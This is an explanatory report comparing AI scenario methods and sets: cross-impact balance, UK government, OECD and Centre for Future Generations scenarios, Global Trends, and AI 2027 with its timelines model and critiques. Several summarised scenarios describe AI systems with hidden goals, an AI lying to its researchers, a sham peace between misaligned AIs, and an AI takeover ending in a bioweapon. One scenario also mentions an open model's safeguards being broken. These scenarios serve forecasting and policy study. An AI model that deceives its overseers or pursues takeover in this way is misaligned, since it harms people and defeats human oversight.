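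The scenario with fast growth, high cooperation and strict rules fails. High cooperation gives fast growth −1 and strict rules give it −2, a total of −3. Opposite states have opposite totals, so slow growth scores higher, at +3. The next table gives the totals for all eight combinations. A negative total means that the opposite state scores higher.

| Growth / cooperation / rules | Total for growth state | Total for cooperation state | Total for rules state | Consistent? |
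|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast / high / strict | −3 | 0 | +3 | No |
| Fast / high / lax | 0 | −2 | −3 | No |
| Fast / low / strict | 0 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Fast / low / lax | +3 | +2 | +1 | Yes |
| Slow / high / strict | +3 | +2 | +1 | Yes |
| Slow / high / lax | 0 | 0 | −1 | No |
| Slow / low / strict | 0 | −2 | −3 | No |
| Slow / low / lax | −3 | 0 | +3 | No |

Two of the eight combinations remain. In one, rival states race ahead under lax rules, and in the other, cooperating states keep strict rules and AI advances slowly. A morphological analysis might have kept all eight, since no assumption about one factor flatly rules out an assumption about another. Cross-impact balance (CIB) analysis eliminates more because it adds up pressures that are each too weak to rule anything out.

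### How much depends on a single score

The Cascade Institute, in *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, calls the method mathematically rigorous, which is fair for the search, but the scores are still judgements. For example, if an expert thinks rapid progress would alarm governments a little more and raises the score for fast growth's effect on strict rules from +1 to +2, a third scenario becomes consistent: fast growth, low cooperation and strict rules. It qualifies only through ties, because all three of its totals are zero. If the expert chooses +3, this scenario gets firmer support and the race under lax rules disappears from the results.

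Well-informed people could defend any of these three scores. Whether the final scenarios include a lax-rules race depends on one opinion about how governments would react, and a reader who saw only those scenarios would not know this. A reader with the matrix could find the score and dispute it, which is harder to do with a workshop's unwritten reasoning.

Analysts can test for such fragility by varying the scores. Ross and Ross (2026) did this in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, a study of Germany's energy transition to 2050. They used 15 descriptors with three states each, which combine in over 14 million ways and require 1,890 scores. One language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played a panel of five experts who argued about each score, agreed on a number and stated how confident they were. Ross and Ross then varied the scores at random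 many times, changing those the panel was least confident in the most, and counted a scenario as robust if it usually stayed consistent. The scores with the lowest confidence typically changed by 1.5 points, more than enough to alter the result of the three-descriptor example.

Such a test detects sensitivity to random error but wouldn't detect a mistake that the whole panel shared, which is a serious possibility when one model plays all five experts. Readers can look up the reason for any score in the transcripts, but these run to more than 250,000 words, and few readers will check many of the 1,890 scores.

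### Consistent does not mean likely

CIB scores measure influence and contain no probabilities. The two surviving worlds in the example have identical totals, so the calculation gives no reason to expect one more than the other. Nor does it show that either is likely, since a self-sustaining arrangement can still be improbable. For example, driving on the left in every European country would sustain itself, because no driver would gain by switching sides, but almost nobody expects it to come about.

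Inconsistent combinations can occur while the world is changing. Weimer-Jehle has a computer start from an inconsistent scenario and repeatedly switch the descriptors that are out of balance until nothing changes. The combinations along the way are called transients. Suppose the AI example starts with fast growth, high cooperation and lax rules, and that a descriptor stays as it is when there is a tie. Cooperation and rules are both out of balance. If both switch at once, the world moves to fast growth, low cooperation and strict rules. The rules then loosen, and the world settles into the lax-rules race.

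Weimer-Jehle also describes a procedure in which only the descriptor furthest out of balance switches. Under this procedure, from the same starting point, governments tighten the rules while they are still cooperating. Strict rules and cooperation slow AI growth, and the world settles into the cooperative scenario. Both procedures have the same two stable outcomes, but the order of events determines which one the world reaches. The steps have no fixed length, so the transition to a stable outcome could last for weeks or for decades. A government facing fast growth and lax rules today also needs to plan for that period, which the list of consistent scenarios leaves out.

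The scores may also change. Ross and Ross acknowledge that their method does not model breaks in which a system starts to work differently, and AI takeoff could be one. If AI systems took over most AI research, for example, rivalry between states might affect the speed of progress much more or much less than it does now, and a matrix experts had filled in beforehand would no longer apply.

### Judging a scenario set

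Four criteria help in judging a scenario set, whatever method produced it. Plausibility and internal consistency apply to each scenario separately. A scenario can be free of contradictions and still be implausible because it requires something that could not happen by the date in question. Coverage and distinctness apply to the set as a whole. Coverage is the range of relevant futures that the set spans, and distinctness means that the scenarios differ enough for a strategy to succeed in one and fail in another. Even a set that meets all four criteria can be useless to its intended users, as Shell's planners found in 1971.

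The criteria can conflict. According to Weimer-Jehle, most users probably want three to six clearly different scenarios, but a matrix may produce many more or fewer, and they may all look alike. When there are too many, analysts can select those that differ on the most descriptors. When there are too few, they can include some that narrowly fail the consistency test, because the scores are uncertain.

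The AI example has too few consistent scenarios. Its two differ on every descriptor, which makes them as distinct as possible, but neither would help a regulator who wants to know how strict rules would work when AI advances fast. Adding the two combinations that come closest to being consistent would fill that gap and bring the total to four. Each of the four would still pair either fast growth with low cooperation or slow growth with high cooperation. Planners who wanted to examine fast progress among cooperating states would have to add that scenario themselves and explain what could keep the cooperation going.

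## AI scenario sets from governments and institutes

The UK government has published a scenario much like the one missing from that example. In it, AI keeps advancing quickly while allied countries cooperate on safety. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) added it to its set in June 2026 to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, have published their own sets. None of the three attaches likelihoods to its scenarios. Each had to choose which uncertainties to vary, and those choices limit which futures the scenarios can help readers prepare for.

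### Britain's two sets

Officials wrote the first British set quickly, to inform the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) warns that they may have missed evidence or perspectives as a result. The officials consulted more than 70 experts and settled on five critical uncertainties: AI's capability, who controls it and can use it, its safety, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. They used morphological analysis to cut the 32 possible combinations to 13 consistent ones, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

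The officials deliberately left out any largely benign future. They wanted scenarios that civil servants could use to test new policies, so they assumed the UK government would take no new action. Most of the experts thought good outcomes would require such action.

For the 2026 set, the office kept the method but changed the axes. In the first set, it had treated job losses as part of how widely people use AI. After comments from reviewers, it gave job losses their own axis, since a company can use AI heavily without dismissing anyone. The table gives the scores in both sets, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A high score for access means many companies compete and anyone can obtain good models. A high score for security means AI systems stay under control and criminals do limited damage with them.

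| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2023 set* | | | | | | |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | – | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | – | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | – | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | – | 2 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 |
| *2026 set* | | | | | | |
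| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The 2026 scores are relative to the range that the office considers plausible for 2030, so a score of 1 can still describe a world with a great deal of AI. In Slow Burn, AI systems write nearly all code and outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, but they still struggle with open-ended work, and organisations give them little freedom to act. The scores are also less precise than they appear, since an annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access and the main text gives it a 3.

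In Open Frontier, progress is equally slow, but models that anyone can download come close to the best commercial ones. This lowers costs for businesses and helps criminals. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems altogether. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work from 2029. The leading system has acquired hidden goals during training, and an arms race between the United States and China leads people to dismiss the warning signs.

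Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy describe the same AI capabilities in almost the same words, so the scenarios differ because of how companies and governments respond. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks, partly because computing power is scarce. Most companies use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, most firms automate jobs that people can do remotely, and only half the workers who lose their jobs find new ones.

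The economic results depend on whether other spending makes up for lost household consumption, which is not one of the scenario axes. In Transformation Economy, falling wages reduce consumer spending and profits flow abroad, so growth suffers. In Take-Off, job losses are even heavier, yet the economy booms because investment and luxury spending by the rich fill the gap. A finance ministry would want to vary this assumption separately, since it determines whether mass unemployment comes with a recession or a boom.

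The office also could not keep British policy out of the scenarios entirely. Augmented Growth depends on shared safety standards among allies, including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, and it features public services that AI has transformed. Both would require decisions by British ministers. A health official who uses this scenario to test a plan for AI in hospitals is therefore assuming a world where a similar plan has already worked.

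### The OECD's four speeds

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) focuses more narrowly on how capable AI could become. It uses nine indicators: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition (checking one's own reasoning), knowledge and memory, vision, physical manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The leading systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine.

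The four scenarios differ in how fast these scores rise. Hobbs and colleagues also extrapolated time horizons to mid-2030 and gave each scenario a historical comparison.

| Scenario | Assumption about time horizons | Software horizon in mid-2030, at 50 per cent success | Change in the nine indicators | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | They double once more, then stop | 4 hours | None | Speed of passenger aircraft, flat after 1960 |
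| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the last | 2 days | Four rise by one level | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | They keep doubling at the current rate | 24 days | All rise, two of them by two levels | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10 per cent faster | Over a month | Seven reach human level; the two physical ones reach 4 | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

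Modest changes in the growth rate lead to very different outcomes by mid-2030. The evidence in the paper runs to October 2025, when software horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would double eight times by mid-2030, growing roughly 250-fold. If each doubling took 30 per cent longer than the one before, the horizon would double fewer than five times and grow about 25-fold.

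The accelerating assumption can't hold for long, because it makes the horizon infinite before the end of 2031. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last, the intervals are 7 months, 6.3, 5.67 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months. The formula is useful only for drawing a steep curve up to 2030. The stalled scenario set its horizon too low, since the best models had passed its four hours by the time the paper appeared in February 2026.

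All four scenarios assume that the nine abilities keep their present order, with language ahead and robotics behind. Eight variants, two for each scenario, relax this assumption. In "Forgetful AI", progress continues but systems still can't retain what they learn on the job, which also holds back their social skills and problem solving. In "Simple Robots", general progress slows while robots learn to cope with clutter and changing light. The two variants of the accelerating scenario are AGI, with human-level scores on all nine abilities, and superintelligence. The variants are useful because employers and regulators deal with particular abilities. Forgetful AI and simple robots, for instance, would affect a care home very differently.

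Hobbs and colleagues also list arguments for and against each scenario. One argument against a stall is that researchers have kept finding better algorithms and will probably find more. One argument against acceleration is that shortages of energy or computing power could hold back research even if AI does much of the work. They interviewed nine experts, whose expectations for 2030 mostly fell between slowing and continuing progress. Some thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, and others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

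A drawback of this approach for policymakers is that each scenario can have several causes. Progress might stall because the technology reaches its limits, investors withdraw, or a worried public demands a halt. The indicator scores would be the same in each case, but a government would face a disappointed industry in one and a political movement in another.

### The Centre for Future Generations' branching stories

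The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* is a set of five stories, each with two endings. The Centre worked on it from August 2024 to April 2025, starting with 25 factors and keeping the nine that seemed most relevant to decisions and least dependent on one another. Unlike the British axes, the nine factors are yes-or-no questions, most with measurable thresholds. "Automated AI R&D", for example, means AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold. A "multilateral AI safety agreement" must bind at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU. A reader in 2030 could look up most of the answers, but could not check a score of 3 for adoption in the same way.

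Nine such questions have 2^9, or 512, possible sets of answers. The Centre ruled out combinations of two or three answers that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the remaining sets into about ten storylines. It published its reasons, so outsiders can check them, and some are open to challenge.

It ruled out arms races between the United States and China in worlds without automated AI research, on the grounds that governments would not make AI a security priority without the rapid gains such research brings. By contrast, the British Open Frontier scenario combines slow progress and no fully automated AI research with cyberwarfare between states and a conflict in East Asia that disrupts the supply of chips.

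The Centre also excluded worlds with no safety agreement in which one developer leads all others by at least a year while the top American developer is less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one. The leader in such a world could not be American, because it would then be at least a year ahead of the top Chinese developer. Read literally, the rule removes every world without an agreement in which a Chinese company leads by at least a year, and the explanation given for the rule does not mention this.

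The Centre also excluded worlds in which powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) cause no large-scale harm. It did so to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought such worlds unlikely. Irrelevance was not among Ritchey's grounds for excluding a pair, and excluding these worlds makes the set a poor guide to whether open models are dangerous, because the Centre decided in advance to concentrate on cases where they are.

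The published stories group the results by two broader questions: whether AI automates AI research and progress is fast, and whether one actor dominates. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits; in Big AI, a few companies control capable agents; in Diplomacy, governments cooperate after a frightening incident; in Arms Race, the United States and China compete; and in Take-off, AI rapidly improves itself.

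Each story runs to a turning point and then splits into two endings. In Plateau, a fictional company called FrontierAI starts a training run in 2027 with five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending, the result disappoints, AI shares crash, and society gradually finds good uses for the tools it has. In the other, the training run succeeds and a rival openly releases a similar model. By December 2027 a research collective has broken through the open model's safeguards, and criminals use the uncensored versions that follow to automate their hacking. This ending doesn't fit the title well, because it depends on a breakthrough. But splitting the story at one event lets a reader see how much follows from it, which is harder when two scenarios differ on every axis.

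Twenty experts, none directly affiliated with an AI company, commented on the drafts. Their comments led to changes in content as well as wording. The Centre had first assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. After the experts described a long standoff between rival blocs as another possibility, the Centre wrote an ending for each.

### Which uncertainties the sets vary

| Uncertainty | GO-Science, 2023 set | Government Office for Science, 2026 set | Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | Centre for Future Generations |
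|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability | Axis | Axis | The only thing varied, through nine indicators | Two core questions |
| Concentration and access | Axis | Axis | Possible influence on progress | Three core questions |
| Control and security | Axis | Axis | Not varied | Two core questions |
| Adoption | Axis | Axis | Possible influence on progress | Left out of the core as a consequence |
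| Labour | Part of adoption | Axis | Not varied | Left out of the core as a consequence |
| International cooperation | Axis | Axis | Possible influence on progress | Two core questions |
| Public trust | No axis | Part of adoption | Possible influence on progress | Left out of the core as a cause |
| AI consciousness or welfare | No axis | One remark in Take-Off | Not varied | Left out of the core as a cause |
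| Physical limits (chips, energy, data) | Part of access | Part of capability | Possible influence on progress | Left out of the core as a cause |

The pace of capability gains is the only factor that varies in every set. Concentration, control and international cooperation appear in all but the OECD's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that these are the right axes, because the teams overlapped, and people who read and review one another's work are likely to notice and miss the same uncertainties. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who co-wrote the OECD paper, commented on the Centre's drafts, and Hobbs also advised on the 2026 British set. The Centre cited Britain's first set to support its choice of method.

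The most surprising gap in these sets is public trust. No set has a scenario in which AI is capable and safe but most people refuse to use it. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that trust could be among the most important influences on adoption, but in its scenarios trust changes only as part of other storylines. The Centre considered a backlash in which more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens want to end AI progress, but left it out of the core because it would matter mainly by making a slowdown or a treaty more likely.

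The Centre applied similar reasoning to a world in which half of Americans think AI systems are conscious, and concluded that this would mostly affect the chances of a treaty. In the British Take-Off scenario, some people argue for AI rights, but the scenario describes no consequences of this. A legislator who wanted to know how recognising such rights would affect companies, courts or safety testing would have to write a new scenario.

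Chips, energy and data appear in the sets mainly as limits on how capable AI becomes. They could also matter later, if very capable AI exists but there are too few data centres to run it for everyone. The British office says this may happen in many futures. In its Augmented Growth scenario, scarce computing power helps to protect jobs, but the office's set has no axis to show what would happen to those jobs if the shortage ended.

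Some uncertainties appear in the sets but always vary together. The British office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, while conceding that laws, costs or distrust could prevent this. In its first set, Unpredictable Advanced AI combined the highest capability with a score of 2 for use. The 2026 set has no similar scenario, and none like the old Knife's Edge, which scored 5 for capability and 4 for safety. The office merged these two scenarios into Take-Off, which scores 1 for security. The new set therefore includes the most capable AI only in a form that people can't control, so readers can't use the set to ask who would benefit from such AI if it were safe.

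In both scenario sets that describe international cooperation, it comes after something goes wrong. In Augmented Growth, allies agree on standards after malfunctions and misuse frighten them, and cooperation in the Centre's Diplomacy also depends on a public crisis. This is reasonable, since disasters have often prompted treaties. But officials negotiating an agreement today can't wait for a disaster, and neither set describes how they might succeed without one.

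The scenario sets disagree about what determines job losses. The Centre left job losses out of its core questions because it considered them largely dependent on how independently AI can work. The two British scenarios with identical AI capabilities suggest otherwise, since job losses score 2 in Augmented Growth and 4 in Transformation Economy. These scores are assumptions, but the reasons behind them, such as scarce computing power and companies' choice between expanding and cutting staff, are plausible enough to justify giving employment its own axis.

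### Global Trends, 1997 to 2025

The best-known government scenarios of recent decades covered the world as a whole and treated AI as one technology among many. The US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the intelligence agencies, published its first Global Trends report in 1997 and a new one roughly every four years, around the start of a presidential term. Each looked about 15 or 20 years ahead. The seventh and last, *Global Trends 2040*, appeared in March 2021.

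ODNI's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) starts with "structural forces" in population, the environment, economics and technology, then considers how people and governments might respond, and ends with five scenarios for 2040. In Renaissance of Democracies, the United States and its allies lead a revival of open societies. In A World Adrift, rules are weak and China is stronger, while in Competitive Coexistence, the United States and China trade as they compete. In Separate Silos, the world divides into self-sufficient blocs, and in Tragedy and Mobilization, a food crisis brings countries together.

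This design affected how the report could treat AI. The Council's website describes structural forces as "somewhat knowable or forecastable with data", which makes them similar to Wack's predetermined elements. That description suits population, because everyone who will be over 20 in 2040 had been born by the time the report came out, but it suits AI much less well. In the report, published twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the analysts expected AI to spread through almost every part of life by 2040. But none of the five scenarios depends on whether AI progress stalls or accelerates, which is the question all the recent AI scenario sets start from.

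Earlier editions had a similar gap. The 2012 edition, which looked ahead to 2030, discussed robots, self-driving vehicles and the analysis of very large datasets. It also listed eight shocks that could upset its projections, including a severe pandemic, the collapse of the euro and a solar storm, but not a sudden advance in AI.

The Global Trends series ended before an edition could take account of the new AI systems. In August 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she would cut her office, which oversees the Council, by more than 40 per cent. ODNI (2025) put the saving at over $700 million a year. The cuts closed the Strategic Futures Group, the Council's long-range unit, whose main task was writing the series.

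A 2025 edition already existed in draft. Gabbard's office said that the draft broke professional standards to promote a political agenda. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials said that its warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without reading the draft, but in both, political leaders cancelled the report because of what it said. Any scenario team inside a government runs this risk when it describes a future its superiors do not want to discuss.

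## Scenarios as dated forecasts, with AI 2027 as the main case

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a single future in dated instalments, month by month once the story reaches 2027. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy. The forecast can therefore turn out wrong, whereas an office that publishes five futures without likelihoods makes no claim about which one will happen. *AI 2027* leaves out recommendations, which came in a 2026 sequel, *AI 2040*. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the sequel describes what the team thinks should happen instead.

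### The case for writing a single story

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, said the team wrote the scenario because many people argued that AI might take over, but few had worked out what that would look like in practice. Working out the details exposes gaps that are easy to miss in a general argument. In the scenario's hopeful ending, the leading company slows down for a few months and solves alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match those its developers intend. The team also tried to write a version in which alignment takes much longer, but they couldn't think of believable international politics that would allow such a delay. Someone who simply recommends slowing down can easily overlook this problem. The failed attempt doesn't show that a long delay is impossible, since people who know more about diplomacy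 might find a way.

A detailed story also makes criticism more specific, because a reader who finds the ending absurd has to say which step fails. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, offered readers $100 for each error they found, at least $250 for an argument that would have changed the scenario substantially, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

Finally, events can contradict dated claims. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast, for instance, that the AI agents of mid-2025 would score 65 per cent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. Test scores are public, but the most important claims are harder to check. An AI with hidden goals would try to conceal them, so outsiders might never learn whether that part of the forecast had come true.

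Lifland also hoped that a story would feel more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument would. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read AI 2027, including US Vice President JD Vance. But a story can feel real without being accurate, and every added detail makes it less likely to happen as written.

### How the team wrote it

Lifland wrote most of a first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had published a similar story, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security. The team wrote one period at a time, starting with the present to mid-2025 and asking at each step what would happen next, until it reached an ending. Then it scrapped the draft and started again. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last,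 to make them more engaging.

The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, war games that simulate the development of AGI, and more than 100 people commented on the scenario. AI 2027 uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and places its competitors three to nine months behind. The size of this lead matters to the plot because a company that is well ahead can pause without being overtaken. Kokotajlo has since written that he doesn't expect any real company to lead by so much.

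The AI 2027 team finished the darker ending first, then wrote the hopeful one as a branch from roughly the same premises. They worried a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. Lifland told AXRP that even in the hopeful ending, the people in charge can't be confident that their few extra months will be enough.

In the story, the AI agents of 2025 are unreliable, but OpenBrain uses them to speed up its own research. China, short of chips, pools its AI researchers and in early 2027 steals OpenBrain's best model. OpenBrain's AI soon does all the company's coding and then all its research, and each generation builds a more capable one until superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. The AI acquires goals of its own, and researchers catch it lying about work that could expose those goals. The evidence leaks, and a committee of company leaders and officials must decide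 whether to slow down. In the first ending, the committee decides to keep racing. The AI wins the government's trust, makes a sham peace with China's equally misaligned AI, builds a robot economy, and kills almost everyone with a bioweapon in 2030. In the second, the committee slows down, and outside researchers help OpenBrain switch to AI whose reasoning people can read, which leads to a superintelligence loyal to the committee. The committee uses its power largely for good, and the American AI gets China's misaligned AI to cooperate by offering it resources in deep space.

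### Which numbers came from models

The AI 2027 website includes five research supplements. The team worked on its forecasts and the story at the same time, and the supplements influenced the story to different degrees.

| Supplement | Question | Effect on the story |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | How much computing power will companies and countries have? | The team did much of this early and copied the figures into the story |
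| Timelines | When will AI automate coding? | Kokotajlo's judgement set the date; the model mainly explained and checked it |
| Takeoff | How soon does superintelligence follow? | Helped to space the milestones |
| AI goals | What would a misaligned AI want? | The team listed possibilities and used the one it found likeliest |
| Security | Could China steal the best model? | Confirmed that a theft was likely and informed details of the cyberattacks |

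Even the most likely option could be improbable. In the story, the AI comes to value power, resources and other things that help with almost any goal as ends in themselves. Lifland recalled giving this outcome perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance. A story about a misaligned AI has to give it some goal, and every other specific guess seemed less likely.

### Why 2027 was the mode and not the median

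When the project began, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, meaning he saw a 50 per cent chance of it arriving by then. By publication his median was 2028, largely because of an early version of the timelines model. Lifland's median was 2031. The team kept 2027 because moving the plot back a year would have taken a lot of work and its members still considered 2027 the most likely single year or close to it.

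The most likely year is called the mode. An invented distribution shows how it can differ from the median.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12% | 12% |
| 2027 | 22% | 34% |
| 2028 | 18% | 52% |
| 2029 | 12% | 64% |
| 2030 | 8% | 72% |
| 2031–2035 | 14% | 86% |
| After 2035 or never | 14% | 100% |

The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, but the median is 2028, when the cumulative probability first passes 50 per cent. The median is later because AGI could arrive decades later than expected but only a year or two earlier. Although 2027 is the most likely year, there is a 78 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive then.

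When the AI Futures Project published new forecasts around the end of 2025, several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old mode with a new median. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists articles that did this, including one in the Guardian. Measured consistently, Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The team conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians prominently. It had put them in a footnote to a scenario titled *AI 2027*.

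Choosing the most likely outcome for each month can also make a scenario too uneventful. In Lifland's example, each month has a 3 per cent chance of some extraordinary event. A writer who always chooses the most likely outcome will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97^24, or 52 per cent. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably should have included more of these events.

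### The timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineers. The definition also requires that the company can run 30 copies of the AI per human research engineer on 5 per cent of its computing power.

Their simpler method extrapolates the growth of time horizons, as measured by the research organisation METR. In March 2025, the longest horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was 15 minutes, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45 per cent that each doubling would take 10 per cent less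 time than the last, and 10 per cent that the doublings would slow down.

The table shows when the horizon would reach each threshold, before any other adjustments and counting 2,000 hours as a year's work.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10 per cent faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
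| Any length, however great | Unlimited | – | By December 2028 |

The choice of threshold changes the date by more than two years on the steady curve but by only eight months on the accelerating curve. The effect is smaller on the accelerating curve because its horizon becomes infinite after a fixed time (here 45 months), as it also does in the OECD's accelerating scenario.

Lifland and Jurkovic also assumed that AI would speed up AI research before it could fully automate coding, and this assumption had a large effect. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes a later replacement for their model, reports that with Lifland's central values and all adjustments, the accelerating curve gave January 2027 and the steady one September 2028.

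The second method, which the team preferred, starts from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives central estimates in months, assuming AI progress continues at its 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | FutureSearch |
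|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch expected AI to learn longer tasks sooner than Lifland did, but to struggle more with messy codebases and vague instructions. Its median forecast from this method was 2032, against 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Allowing for influences outside the model moved these dates to 2033, 2030 and 2028. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's own account, attributes the extra year in FutureSearch's forecast mainly to possible government intervention, geopolitical crises, stumbles by the leading companies, and those companies' interest in other products.

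*Comments on AI 2027* raises a more general objection to the second method, which is that people keep discovering new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The team's side replied that earlier tests had been more obviously far from real work. That is a fair distinction, but a forecaster can still only guess how much time to allow for unseen gaps. Lifland guessed five and a half months, and FutureSearch guessed nearly fifteen.

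### What the critics found

The most detailed critique came in mid-2025 from a pseudonymous computational physicist who read the model's code as well as its description. The physicist mainly criticized the accelerating curve. Because it reaches infinity on a date that doesn't depend on the starting horizon, the data on what AI can do now hardly affect the result. Another reader had tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026.

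The physicist also showed that the historical data barely constrained the forecast. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted METR's eleven data points about equally well. One projected an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other projected a horizon of a few months.

Other problems concerned presentation. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen. Their "steady" curve also accelerated once they added the effect of AI on research. A graph that the team had shared publicly as AI 2027's prediction did not come from the model.

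Kokotajlo and Lifland paid the physicist $500. They accepted that the graph was unrepresentative, withdrew one argument for acceleration, and agreed that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model. But they defended using judgement, since nobody has data on AI systems more capable than any that exist. Lifland calculated that the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would still exceed 10 per cent without built-in acceleration. Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked which model people should use instead. The physicist declined to offer one and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

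The critique weakens the impression that calculation had pointed to 2027 more than it weakens the claim that 2027 was possible. It also came from someone working in their spare time, after the scenario had spread widely. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent institutions routinely test influential AI forecasting models, as happens with climate and economic models.

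### The December 2025 model

The team's revision supported part of the critique. Better modelling changed the team's views more than new evidence did. With Lifland's central values, the new model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the accelerating version of the old model. The AI Futures Project attributed about two years of the difference to a smaller boost from AI that can't yet fully automate coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, where each improvement in software takes more research than the last, and a programming error had made the boost too large. Three other changes added about one year each: slower growth in computing power and staff, counting the computing power that experiments require, and revised estimates, mostly of time horizons.

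The new model also made a fast takeoff less likely. In the old model's central case, each doubling of AI's boost to research took about 70 per cent as long as the one before, which produced the story's explosion in capabilities. In the new central case, if progress came only from improvements in AI's research judgement, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer than the last. More computing power can still speed up progress, and Lifland put the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year at 30 per cent.

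New evidence then moved the forecasts earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that coding agents had improved faster than they expected, even though events were moving only about 65 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding, a slightly easier milestone, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo moved his partly because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one. In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), one forecaster moved from 2032 to 2031.

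Nobody knows what time horizon full automation requires, and in its next quarterly update the team gave most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers. That measure is more clearly linked to automation, but the available figures come partly from surveys of AI companies' own employees.

### Stories written in reply

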